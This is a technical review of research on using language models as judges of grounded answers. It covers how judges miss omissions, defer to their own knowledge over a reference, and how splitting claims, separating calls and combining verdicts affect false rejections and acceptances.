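Outright refusals are harder to handle. Von Däniken and colleagues told the models exactly what to write when refusing, so they could find refusals by searching for that phrase. When a chatbot instead replies "You may want to check with the store", a judge has to recognize the refusal and know whether the evidence contained the answer.

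The list of points can come from the question, a reference answer or the evidence, and each source has its own gaps.

The question includes only what the customer knew to ask, but someone who knows the subject can work out some of what else the answer needs. For each entry, the people who wrote the lists for EVIDENT asked whether the answer would be a lucky guess if the agent had not checked it. For a request for compact furniture for occasional guests, the list required evidence that the furniture could serve as a bed and suited a small room. Two annotators independently wrote lists for 50 tasks, and a third judged their lists equivalent for 48 of them. Such a list specifies which facts an answer needs but not their values, so the judge must still get the figure of 15% from the evidence.

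A reference answer contains the values, but a list based on it will leave out whatever the answer leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI "scribes", which listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's note. Researchers often score these notes against one that a clinician wrote. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinicians' notes with the transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes came from two collections, which averaged 10.7 and 7.1 material discrepancies per note. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies, material or not, were missing facts. A judge with a list based on these notes would pass a scribe that left out the same facts. Some of the gaps may have been deliberate, because a concise note need not repeat everything the patient said.

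An incomplete list causes a different error if the judge treats it as everything an answer may say. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a news article and asked it to find errors in summaries of the article. It wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they added a good human-written summary as a reference, the share rose to 70%, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. They attribute this to the judge flagging faithful sentences whose content the reference left out. The test used one judge and one dataset, but repeat runs gave nearly the same result.

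The reference helped on questions with a single correct answer. A judge that had only the reference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 with the supporting text. Questions about a shop's returns policy fall somewhere in between, because only one fee is correct but many acceptable answers can mention it.

A list drawn from the evidence should be the most complete, but it tends to include too much. Fox and colleagues' simplest version extracted about 62 facts from each consultation. No real note contains them all, so the judge flagged 98.7% of the notes that were complete by a more selective standard.

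### Why judges miss omissions

Fox and colleagues, who work for the company Composo, then tested whether judges can find omissions at all. The judges they tested included Composo's own production judge.

The researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. Models listed the important facts from each transcript, and other models audited the list. The clinician's note was then revised to include every fact on the list. The researchers made flawed copies of this complete version by removing, adding or altering one fact. The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an addition or alteration, and 112 complete notes. Removing a fact entirely was difficult because notes repeat information, and only 71 of 126 attempts to erase every trace of a fact passed verification. As a result, 143 of the 293 notes with an omission still contain a fragment or restatement of the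 removed fact.

The eighteen judge configurations fall into three groups:

- Eight simple judges cover every combination of three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether to answer yes or no or give a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or combine eight attempts.
- Eight judges resemble tools in use. They include three wordings of Composo's judge, a judge that scores several named qualities, one that writes and answers a checklist, and a hand-written prompt devoted to omissions.
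- Two pipelines list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one.

All the judging used the same GPT-family model. Judges that gave their verdict in a single call had no room to reason first.

The two "pair" columns in the table below show how often the judge scored a flawed note below its complete version. Ties count as half, and chance is 0.5. In practice nobody has both versions, so the last two columns show how often the judge flagged a note when given only that note.

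| Judge checks | Verdict | Times asked | Pair: additions and alterations | Pair: omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
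| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

As expected, judges asked only about support missed omissions. Asking about completeness as well helped very little. With a yes-or-no verdict, the judge then flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission and almost a third of the complete ones. It flagged more notes of both kinds but was not much better at telling them apart.

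Rewording the prompt did not solve the problem either. Deleting the instruction "omissions are NOT errors" from the prompt for Composo's judge lowered the pair score for omissions from 0.518 to 0.505, and telling the judge to report omissions raised it only to 0.556. Software that rewrites prompts automatically found no improvement that held up on new notes. When Fox and colleagues reran two of the simple judges on a Gemini model, one of them flagged about 20% of individual notes with an omission and 1% to 4% of complete ones. The imbalance remained, with pair scores of 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions against 0.951 and 0.961 on additions and alterations.

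Fox and colleagues argue that an invented claim gives the judge some words to check, while an omission leaves nothing to look up. The remedy is to turn the open question "Is anything missing?" into a series of closed ones, such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" They measured the effect on 131 of the omissions, which they had set aside for this purpose:

| Method | Pair: omissions |
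|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| One overall score, with room to reason | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with the list and room to reason | 0.699 |
| A separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

They estimate that having the list accounts for about a third of the improvement from the first row to the last, and that the separate verdicts account for the rest.

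The pipeline must turn its verdicts into a decision about the note, and averaging them loses most of the information. The complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and the notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Fox and colleagues did better with a rule that flags a note if any fact graded "critical" is absent. At the same rate of false alarms, the rule caught 20.6% of the omissions, while averaging caught 7.6%. In the main test, the rule caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes.

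The judge caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2% when a single prompt told it to list the facts and then check them, and allowed it to reason. This approach cost about a tenth as much per note but returned only a score, while the pipeline named the missing fact.

The pipeline has the opposite weakness to an evidence judge. Its pair score on additions and alterations was 0.661, below all eight simple judges, because an invented fact does not remove any required one. Fox and colleagues conclude that such a pipeline also needs a judge that checks support. The single prompt did not have this weakness and scored 0.978.

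One objection is that the pipeline finds omissions in much the same way as the researchers created them. Fox and colleagues reply that the simple 62-fact version did about as well on the pair measure, with different prompts and a different model extracting the facts. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without revealing which judge gave which verdict. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, but the sample was small and the physician was a co-author.

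Neither method is close to reliable. When a full restatement of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note, the pipeline caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those in which an earlier review had found none. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, or 32% and 5% with a stricter threshold. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review had missed.

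### When the judge's own knowledge interferes

The difficulty that some judges had with absurd facts planted in a source also appears when they grade against a reference answer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. Thirteen judges then graded two candidate answers to each question, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. Since their job was to grade against the reference, they should have accepted the second. These are the results for some of them on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was an answer to some other question in the set:

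| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected both candidates every time would score 50%. Llama scored lower, so it must sometimes have accepted the answer that contradicted the reference. Across the judges, scores fell especially sharply for candidates that matched the replaced reference, because the judges rejected them anyway.

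The replacements in this test were often absurd. When Lee and colleagues used plausible wrong answers instead, GPT-4o lost 22 percentage points rather than 49. That version of the test is closer to what a shop would face. For example, a judge that has learned that 30-day return periods are common might reject a correct answer of 14 days.

The judges could follow a replaced reference. When Lee and colleagues chose questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Accuracy fell when the reference conflicted with the judge's own answer, and it fell further when the replacement was a famous person. Worked examples, more detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step did not fix this. The choice of judge made much more difference. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset.

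Even the user's question may lead a judge to grade by its own beliefs. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find wrong answers without giving it any supporting text. It flagged 20% of the correct answers when it was given only the answer and 54% when it was also given the question. They suspect that the question prompted the judge to generate its own answer and grade against that. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so this remains a guess.

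### Agreement with people

Nam and colleagues compared judges with people on 126 of the agents' attempts, using three tests that build on one another: whether the agent completed the task, whether it had also seen the required evidence, and whether the evidence also supported its claims. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of disagreements:

| Judge model | Task completed | Required evidence also seen | Claims also supported |
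|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 6 | 9 |

People and judges disagreed more about evidence than about task success, mainly because of tasks that depended on pictures, icons or layout. These tasks made up a third of the attempts but more than half of the disagreements in the last column. Each test includes the ones before it, so a disagreement about whether the task was completed can also carry over into the other columns.

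Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, found better agreement on evidence than on correctness. They built JAMN Bot, which answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for groundedness, meaning support from the bot's documents, and for correctness, which is about accuracy and so only partly overlaps with adequacy. A filter blocked four of the questions, so these had no groundedness score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the three people was 0.894 for groundedness and 0.687 for correctness. A GPT-5.4 judge also agreed with the human scores more on groundedness (kappa 0.400) than on correctness (kappa 0.144).

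The order did not hold when Farinas and colleagues ran a less compressed version of the same small model on a different service and got better answers. The judge's kappa was then 0.389 for groundedness and 0.463 for correctness, and agreement among the people was 0.661 and 0.643 respectively. JAMN Bot's documents were ten short passages of text, while an EVIDENT judge might have to search dozens of screenshots, which may be why evidence caused more trouble in EVIDENT. One study had 43 questions and the other had 126 attempts, so a few items could change either ranking.

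## Why not let one judge ask both questions?

An evidence judge and an adequacy judge can run on the same model and read the same passage. A developer may therefore prefer to put both questions in one prompt, which saves a call and leaves no verdicts to reconcile. The argument for separate judges has four premises:

1. Support and adequacy can come apart, so one verdict cannot stand for both.
2. A judge tends to find only the faults that its instructions make it list.
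3. A single prompt that asks both questions blurs the two answers.
4. Separate verdicts show what to repair.

Only the premise about blurring requires two judges. A single judge could satisfy the other three by listing the answer's claims and the required points, then returning a verdict on each. The choice between one judge and two therefore depends mostly on how much blurring happens in practice.

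### Different faults, different repairs

The laptop answer that omits the fee and the one that adds free postage would each get different verdicts on support and adequacy. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for judges that relies on this distinction. Some of the benchmark's 2,000 pairs contain two responses equally faithful to the supplied text, one less complete than the other. To make some of these pairs, a model dropped the lines tied to certain citations and expanded on others, so that the omission didn't show in the length.

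Which of two responses people prefer can also depend on the criterion. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of responses to questions about images, one criterion at a time. Completeness and freedom from invented details were among the criteria that most often favored opposite responses, although Xiong and colleagues deliberately kept response pairs with such conflicts.

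A strict rule fails both the answer with the missing fee and the one with the invented postage, although the first needs a sentence added and the second needs one removed. *Thomson* (2026), a report on model training, recommends replacing a single overall judgment with precision (roughly, how much of the answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it contains). According to the report, the developers learned what to improve by breaking these scores down by jurisdiction and type of query. This advice comes from practice rather than an experiment, and following it doesn't require two calls, because a single judge can return both scores or name the missing fee in its explanation.

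Separate verdicts also leave the developer to decide how to weigh them. To settle whether a more relevant but less faithful response is better, Xu and colleagues have the judge consider first whether the system should have refused, then support, then completeness, then conciseness. A judge that returns one overall verdict has to make the same trade-off, but its developer may never learn how. Even with the order spelled out, the best judge tested in early 2025, OpenAI's o1, reached only about 55% consistent accuracy.

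### Which side should the judge break into claims?

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed test of what a judge should list. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". The reference took the place of retrieved evidence. A correct candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported, so the labeling was strict about completeness.

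Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two candidates, making 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was always a word-for-word copy of the reference, labeled "supported". The other depended on the dataset:

- ASQA contains ambiguous questions, and its references cover several readings of each. The second candidate gave the first half of the benchmark's short answers, labeled "partially supported".
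- QAMPARI contains questions with a list of correct answers. The second candidate gave the first half of the list, also labeled "partially supported".
- TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt people into common errors. The second candidate was a wrong answer, typically a popular misconception, labeled "unsupported".

The judges followed one of four designs, each in a single call:

- Answer-side: split the candidate into claims and look for each one in the reference, much as an evidence judge does.
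- Reference-side: split the reference into claims and look for each one in the candidate, much as an adequacy judge does with its list of points.
- Combined: do both and return one verdict.
- Holistic: weigh correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without splitting anything into claims, much as an answer-level judge does.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite ran all four designs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran two. In each cell of the ASQA results below, the first figure is accuracy on all 400 rows, and the second is accuracy on the 200 partially supported ones. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write.

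| Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens per call (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-side | 77.75% / 55.5% | 56.5% / 16% | 55% / 12.5% | 71.5% / 43% | 570 |
| Holistic | 85% / 70% | 72% / 46.5% | 69.75% / 45.5% | 81% / 62% | 493 |
| Reference-side | 97.5% / 95% | 93.25% / 87% | 86.75% / 74.5% | – | 631 |
| Combined | 90% / 80% | 80.25% / 61% | 75.5% / 52% | – | 852 |

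A judge that called every candidate "supported" would score 50%, so the answer-side design was barely useful with GPT-4.1 or Gemini. Both models did far better when they split up the reference instead of the answer. The premise that a judge finds what it lists therefore holds up well here, and what the judge listed mattered more than whether it made a list. The holistic design, which made no list, beat the answer-side design with all four models and used fewer tokens.

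One question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. According to the reference, work began on July 28, 1923, but work on the arch did not begin until October 26, 1928. The candidate gave only the 1923 date. With Opus 4.6, the answer-side judge, which had only that one correct claim to check, called the answer "supported", while the holistic and reference-side judges called it "partially supported".

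Zhang tried other prompt wordings on 50 ASQA rows to test whether wording explained part of the gap, since the holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main answer-side prompt did not. Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with an answer-side prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness", compared with 88% to 94% with the three holistic prompts. This fits Fox and colleagues' finding that asking a judge to look for omissions does little to help it find them. Allowing longer outputs did not close the gap either, nor did asking the holistic judge to fill in the answer-side judge's output fields.

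On the other two datasets, the designs were much closer together:

| Dataset and design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI, answer-side | 97.5% | 92.75% | 95.25% | 96.25% |
| QAMPARI, holistic | 99.25% | 99.75% | 99.25% | 99.5% |
| QAMPARI, reference-side | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.75% | – |
| QAMPARI, combined | 98.25% | 98.75% | 99.25% | – |
| TruthfulQA, answer-side | 97.5% | 97.75% | 96.25% | 97.5% |
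| TruthfulQA, holistic | 97% | 96.75% | 93% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA, reference-side | 98.5% | 97.25% | 95.5% | – |
| TruthfulQA, combined | 98% | 98% | 96.75% | – |

QAMPARI also tests completeness, but a judge can easily see that a list of two car models is shorter than a list of five. The holistic design had nearly perfect accuracy, and the reference-side design used 63% to 69% more tokens to do about as well.

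On TruthfulQA, the order reversed, and the answer-side design beat the holistic design with every model while using slightly fewer tokens. With Gemini and Sonnet, it did better on 12 questions and worse on none. With the other two models, the difference came down to four questions, too few to rule out chance. One question asked which side of the road people have to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer was the right. The holistic judge on Opus 4.6 rated this "partially supported", while the answer-side judge correctly rated it "unsupported". Zhang suggests that checking claims one at a time helps a judge detect contradictions but gives it no list of what is missing. The overstated laptop answer, "The 15% fee always applies", has a similar fault to the driving answer.

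### Why both lists did worse than one

The combined design contains everything in the reference-side design, yet on ASQA it was 7.5 to 13 points less accurate and used about a third more tokens. With each of the three models, it did worse than the reference-side design on 30 to 54 of the 200 questions and better on at most five.

Zhang's experiment does not establish why, but its set-up suggests an explanation. The incomplete ASQA answers came from the benchmark's own correct answers, so there were few errors for the extra check to catch. The judge then had to reach one verdict from two lists, with no rule in the prompt for combining them. For "Yes, within 14 days", the first list would show that the policy backs every claim, which favors "supported". The second would show that the fee and its exemption are missing, which favors "partially supported". A reference-side judge has only the second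 list, so it lacks the first list's reason to be lenient.

If this is right, the combined judge may have found many of the omissions and passed the answers anyway. Zhang scored only the final verdicts, not the lists, so we can't tell from the results whether the judge found the omissions or missed them. A developer whose judge misses the absent fee needs a better way to find omissions, but if the judge lists the fee and still passes the answer, the developer only needs a rule that a program could apply to the list.

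The datasets also barely tested the combined design's main advantage. None of the 1,200 rows is like the free-postage answer, which adds an invented claim to a complete answer. The reference-side prompt does not cover claims outside the reference, so a judge that follows it closely should pass that answer. On TruthfulQA, where the faults were contradictions, the combined design was the most accurate with GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but only by half a point or less.

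### What the labels reward

Based on these results, the holistic design is the first to consider when choosing a judge. It used the fewest tokens on ASQA and QAMPARI, and on QAMPARI no other design beat it by more than half a point. Zhang recommends measuring this baseline before adopting a more elaborate design.

The reference-side design's lead on ASQA is also partly due to how Zhang made the labels. Zhang created a partially supported answer by removing half of the benchmark's answers, and a reference-side judge checks for almost exactly that. Its high score is strong evidence that it enforces completeness, but not that it judges correctness better. None of the prompts defined "partially supported", so a judge that called the 1923 date "supported" may have understood the answer and given the label its ordinary meaning.

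To see how much the standard mattered, Zhang relabeled 60 rows by hand, asking whether each answer was factually correct rather than complete. The new labels differed on nine rows, all of them incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang now considered supported. For example, one answer gave only the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, which was what the question asked, while the reference also described its passage through Congress. The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts matched each set of labels:

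| Judge and labels | Answer-side | Holistic | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, original labels | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6, Zhang's looser labels | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1, original labels | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1, Zhang's looser labels | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, original labels | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, Zhang's looser labels | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The ranking reversed for all three models although no judge changed a verdict, which shows that a design can go from best to worst when the standard changes. The answer-side and holistic designs differ by only one or two rows under the looser labels. Zhang was the only labeler and may have known the judges' verdicts. The sample is also too small to show which design people in general would prefer.

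Answers that a model had written freely were harder to judge. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang labeled all 100 answers "supported" without checking that they covered the reference. The reference-side design accepted between 16% and 38% of them, depending on which model wrote the answers and which judged them. The holistic design accepted 28% to 78%, and the answer-side design 34% to 68%. These figures show how often a reference-side judge can reject answers when the reference contains more than a normal answer would. They do not measure false rejections, because some of the answers must have been incomplete by the strict standard.

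Zhang also cut each answer to roughly its first third and labeled the result "partially supported", but the method failed to shorten 25 answers. Each of those answers therefore appeared twice with conflicting labels, and a consistent judge could match at most 175 of the 200 labels. Holistic judges matched 95 to 123, reference-side judges 97 to 112 and answer-side judges 76 to 103, so the reference-side design no longer had the large lead it had on ASQA.

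### One call or several

Zhang compared prompts within single calls. The results support matching the judge's list to what the label is meant to measure, but they do not show that separate calls work better than a single call.

The results allow a rough estimate of how a two-judge panel would have performed with Opus 4.6 on ASQA. The answer-side and reference-side judges both accepted all 200 complete answers, and the reference-side judge correctly labeled 95% of the incomplete ones. A panel that passed an answer only when both judges called it "supported" would have passed every complete answer and failed at least 95% of the incomplete ones. It would have used about 1,200 tokens per answer, compared with 852 for the combined judge, which correctly labeled 80% of the incomplete answers. But the reference-side judge would have done just as well alone, and so might a program that failed any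 answer for which the combined judge had listed a missing claim.

The usual argument for separate calls is that they reduce the halo effect, a bias known from research on human graders. A grader's overall impression influences scores that should be independent, so that a fluent essay also gets a high mark for its evidence. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with language models, sends each criterion to the judge in its own call, partly for this reason.

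Scoring each quality in a separate call can reduce halo, the correlation among a judge's scores beyond what the quality of the work explains. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored student essays, and using separate calls halved the halo. Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after registering the main plan, and less halo does not necessarily mean more accurate scores. The study also found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained people. Judges do not always blur qualities together. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges separated four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did, while crowd workers gave nearly the same score for all four.

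Xiong and colleagues compared the two arrangements directly. Four models judged pairs of responses to questions about images, either with one criterion per call or with all the criteria in one call. The joint prompt told the judge to treat every criterion independently. The last two columns cover pairs for which people preferred different responses on different criteria, and show how often the judge also split its preferences on at least one of the criteria in conflict. These are the results for open-ended questions:

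| Judge | Accuracy, separate calls | Accuracy, one call | Split preferences, separate calls | Split preferences, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 64.9% | 66.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 60.7% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 68.8% | 64.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7% | 67.1% | 66.5% | 62.6% |

GPT-4o badly blurred the distinction between the criteria in a joint call. The other three models blurred it slightly, and two of them still became more accurate. On reasoning questions, a joint call lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points for GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini, and raised it by 2 points for GPT-5. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier verdicts influence its later ones because it writes them all in one pass.

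In one case, a user asked for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket and a description of his hair. One response said "in his 30s" but added unsupported remarks about his old-fashioned clothes. The other kept to what was visible but said "late 30s to early 40s". In separate calls, o4-mini preferred the first response for completeness and the second for avoiding invention. In a joint call, it preferred the first for both. It faulted the second response on invention for not giving a single decade, which is a failure to follow the request rather than an invention. A judge that marked down the laptop answer's support because the fee was missing would make the same mistake.

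A larger test found little overall difference between judging each criterion in a separate call and judging all the criteria in one call. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who also built Autorubric, describe it in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Three low-cost models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged about 5,000 combinations of an item and a criterion. The items came from nine sets of essays, dialogues and answers that people had already rated. Each model judged every item both ways, with the same wording for each criterion.

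In 16 of the 27 comparisons (three models on nine sets), accuracy differed by at most five points, and another seven were inconclusive. A joint call was clearly better in two and clearly worse in two. Both gains were about six points, on essays by English learners, and they were the only differences that remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

The arrangement did change individual verdicts. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed on 12% to 24% of them, while repeating the same joint calls on a sample changed 7% to 14% of verdicts. The changes went in both directions and largely canceled out, so a developer who measured only accuracy would hardly notice them. A customer might notice if their answer failed under one arrangement and passed under the other.

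Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because a judge has to write a verdict and explanation for every criterion either way. The closest comparison to one judge versus two came from a set of chatbot replies to health questions, with two criteria per reply on average. On that set, separate calls cost about a third more with Luna and Gemini, and accuracy differed by at most half a point for all three models.

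Other evidence favors keeping the questions together. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared grading methods for the research organization RAND. One method gave the judge the experts' rubric in a single call, and another replaced the rubric with a tree of weighted subcriteria written by a model. On a set of potentially harmful chatbot responses, GPT-4.1's average error was 9.8% of the scale with the plain rubric and 23.5% with the tree. The tree also changed the wording and weights of the criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting them up.

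Another of their methods comes closer to how an adequacy judge works. Biologists had written a list of 1 to 22 required points for each of 48 questions, and the judge checked either the whole list in one call or one point per call. The table gives the average error as a share of the scale:

| Judge | Whole list in one call | One point per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
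| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

The three smaller models did better when given one point at a time, and the two larger ones did slightly worse. With only 48 questions, most of these differences could be due to chance, but Dev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to keep several criteria in mind. On a second biology benchmark, a single call worked better for all five models. These models are now old, and current ones may need less help.

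Some judges therefore do blur the two questions, while others do so very little. A developer can test a judge by giving it answers with exactly one planted fault, such as the missing fee, and checking whether its verdict on support also changes.

None of these studies ran an evidence judge and an adequacy judge on the same grounded answers, first in separate calls and then in one. They also gave the judge the same material in both arrangements, so they did not test the advantage of showing each judge only what its question requires, which a single call cannot do. An evidence judge can work without the customer's question, and a judge of responsiveness may do better without the source document, as Jacovi and colleagues found.

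## What does an answer-level judge cost in rejected good answers?

When judges return separate verdicts, a rule has to combine them into one decision about the answer. Adding an answer-level judge to an evidence judge and an adequacy judge gives the system another chance to catch a bad answer or reject a good one. How many more good answers the system rejects depends on the combination rule, how often each judge errs, whether the judges err on the same answers, and how strict the answer-level judge is.

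### Rules for combining verdicts

Four rules are common:

- All must pass: the system accepts an answer only if every judge passes it.
- Any may pass: one favorable verdict is enough.
- Majority: more than half the judges must pass the answer.
- Veto: a named judge, or a minority of a set size, can fail the answer whatever the other judges decide.

An "all must pass" rule gives every judge a veto. In other panels, a veto can apply only in some cases. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a three-judge panel whose "skeptic" had a veto, but the program checked for a two-judge majority before applying it. The skeptic's veto therefore mattered only when no two judges agreed, for instance because one had abstained.

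*Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes a minority veto that fails an output if at least four LLM judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of invalid outputs, compared with 19.2% under majority voting, and passed 95.5% of valid ones. If a judge returns nothing usable, the missing vote has no effect under this rule, but it would count as an objection under a rule that requires a set number of approvals.

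A rule can also send an answer to a person instead of accepting or rejecting it. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that consultants use to decide whether a new version of a RAG application is ready for release. Each check has one of three modes. A failed "block" check blocks the answer, a failed "review" check sends it to a person, and a failed "observe" check only appears in the report. A missing or malformed score can never produce a pass. LLM judges start in review mode and may block answers only after their agreement with human labels in that field has met preset thresholds. Reviewing a good answer takes somebody's time, but the system hasn't rejected it.

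Majority voting suits judges that do the same job, but it works oddly when their scopes differ. Only the evidence judge should object to the laptop answer that adds free postage, and only the adequacy judge to the one that omits the fee. Under a majority rule, these two judges would split on both answers, and the answer-level judge would decide. Under "any may pass", the system would accept both answers, because one judge correctly passes each of them. A panel with divided scopes therefore normally needs "all must pass" or some form of veto.

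### The arithmetic of "all must pass"

A good answer gets through only if every judge passes it. Call the judges' false rejection rates r₁, r₂ and r₃, and their false acceptance rates a₁, a₂ and a₃. If the judges err independently, the rates for the panel are:

false rejection = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

false acceptance = a₁ × a₂ × a₃

Here are some invented rates:

| Judge | False rejection | False acceptance |
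|---|---|---|
| Evidence judge | 5% | 20% |
| Adequacy judge | 8% | 25% |
| Answer-level judge | 15% | 15% |

With only the evidence and adequacy judges, the panel rejects 1 − 0.95 × 0.92 = 12.6% of good answers and accepts 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of bad ones. Adding the answer-level judge raises false rejection to 1 − 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.85 = 25.7% and cuts false acceptance to 0.75%. For 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good, the rules compare as follows:

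| Judges and rule | Good answers rejected (of 800) | Bad answers accepted (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-level judge alone | 120 | 30 |
| Evidence and adequacy, both must pass | 101 | 10 |
| All three must pass | 206 | 1.5 |
| Majority of three | 18 | 20.5 |
| Any of three may pass | 0.5 | 98 |

Under "all must pass", the answer-level judge rejects 105 more good answers and catches 8.5 more bad ones, or about 12 good answers rejected for each bad one caught. Slightly more than half of the 404 answers the three judges reject are good.

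### When judges err on the same answers

Judges' errors are usually not independent, so the panel's error rates can only be given as ranges. Its false rejection rate is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates, so between 15% and 28% here. The answer-level judge adds between 2 and 15 percentage points of that, or 16 to 120 rejected good answers. The panel's false acceptance rate is between zero and the lowest single rate, 15%, so it could accept as many as 30 bad answers instead of the 1.5 expected under independence. When errors overlap more, the answer-level judge rejects fewer additional good answers but also catches fewer additional bad ones.

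Judges' errors can overlap heavily. When all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of similar accuracy.

Errors are also more common in borderline cases. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel judging code rejected 7.5% of correct programs when the vote was not close and 33.7% when it was. Its false acceptance rate rose less steeply, from 39.1% to 53.6%. If grounded answers behave similarly, most false rejections are of close paraphrases and slightly incomplete answers, which an average rate does not show.

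*The FACTS Leaderboard* includes a test with questions about images that applies "all must pass" to two verdicts. A response must cover the essential facts on a human-written list, and it must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses passed the coverage check 67.7% of the time and the contradiction check 58.8% of the time. If the verdicts were independent, 39.8% would have passed both, but 46.9% did. All 15 models passed both checks more often than independence would predict. This doesn't have to come from shared judge error, because a model that recognizes what is in the picture will tend to do well on both checks.

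The benchmark's maintainers also compared these verdicts with human labels. The coverage judge passed only 64.2% of the responses that people considered sufficiently complete, and the contradiction judge passed 82.3% of those that people considered free of contradictions. If both figures apply to whole responses and the errors are independent, the two judges together would reject 47% of good responses. If the errors are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 36% to 54%.

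### Correcting the example for scope

Another problem with the 5% false acceptance rate is that it holds only for answers that both the evidence judge and the adequacy judge should fail. The calculation uses an 80% chance that the evidence judge catches any bad answer, but that judge should pass an answer whose only fault is an omission. If it passes such answers as often as good ones, they get past both judges 0.95 × 0.25 = 24% of the time. By the same reasoning, answers whose only fault is an invented claim get past both judges 0.20 × 0.92 = 18% of the time.

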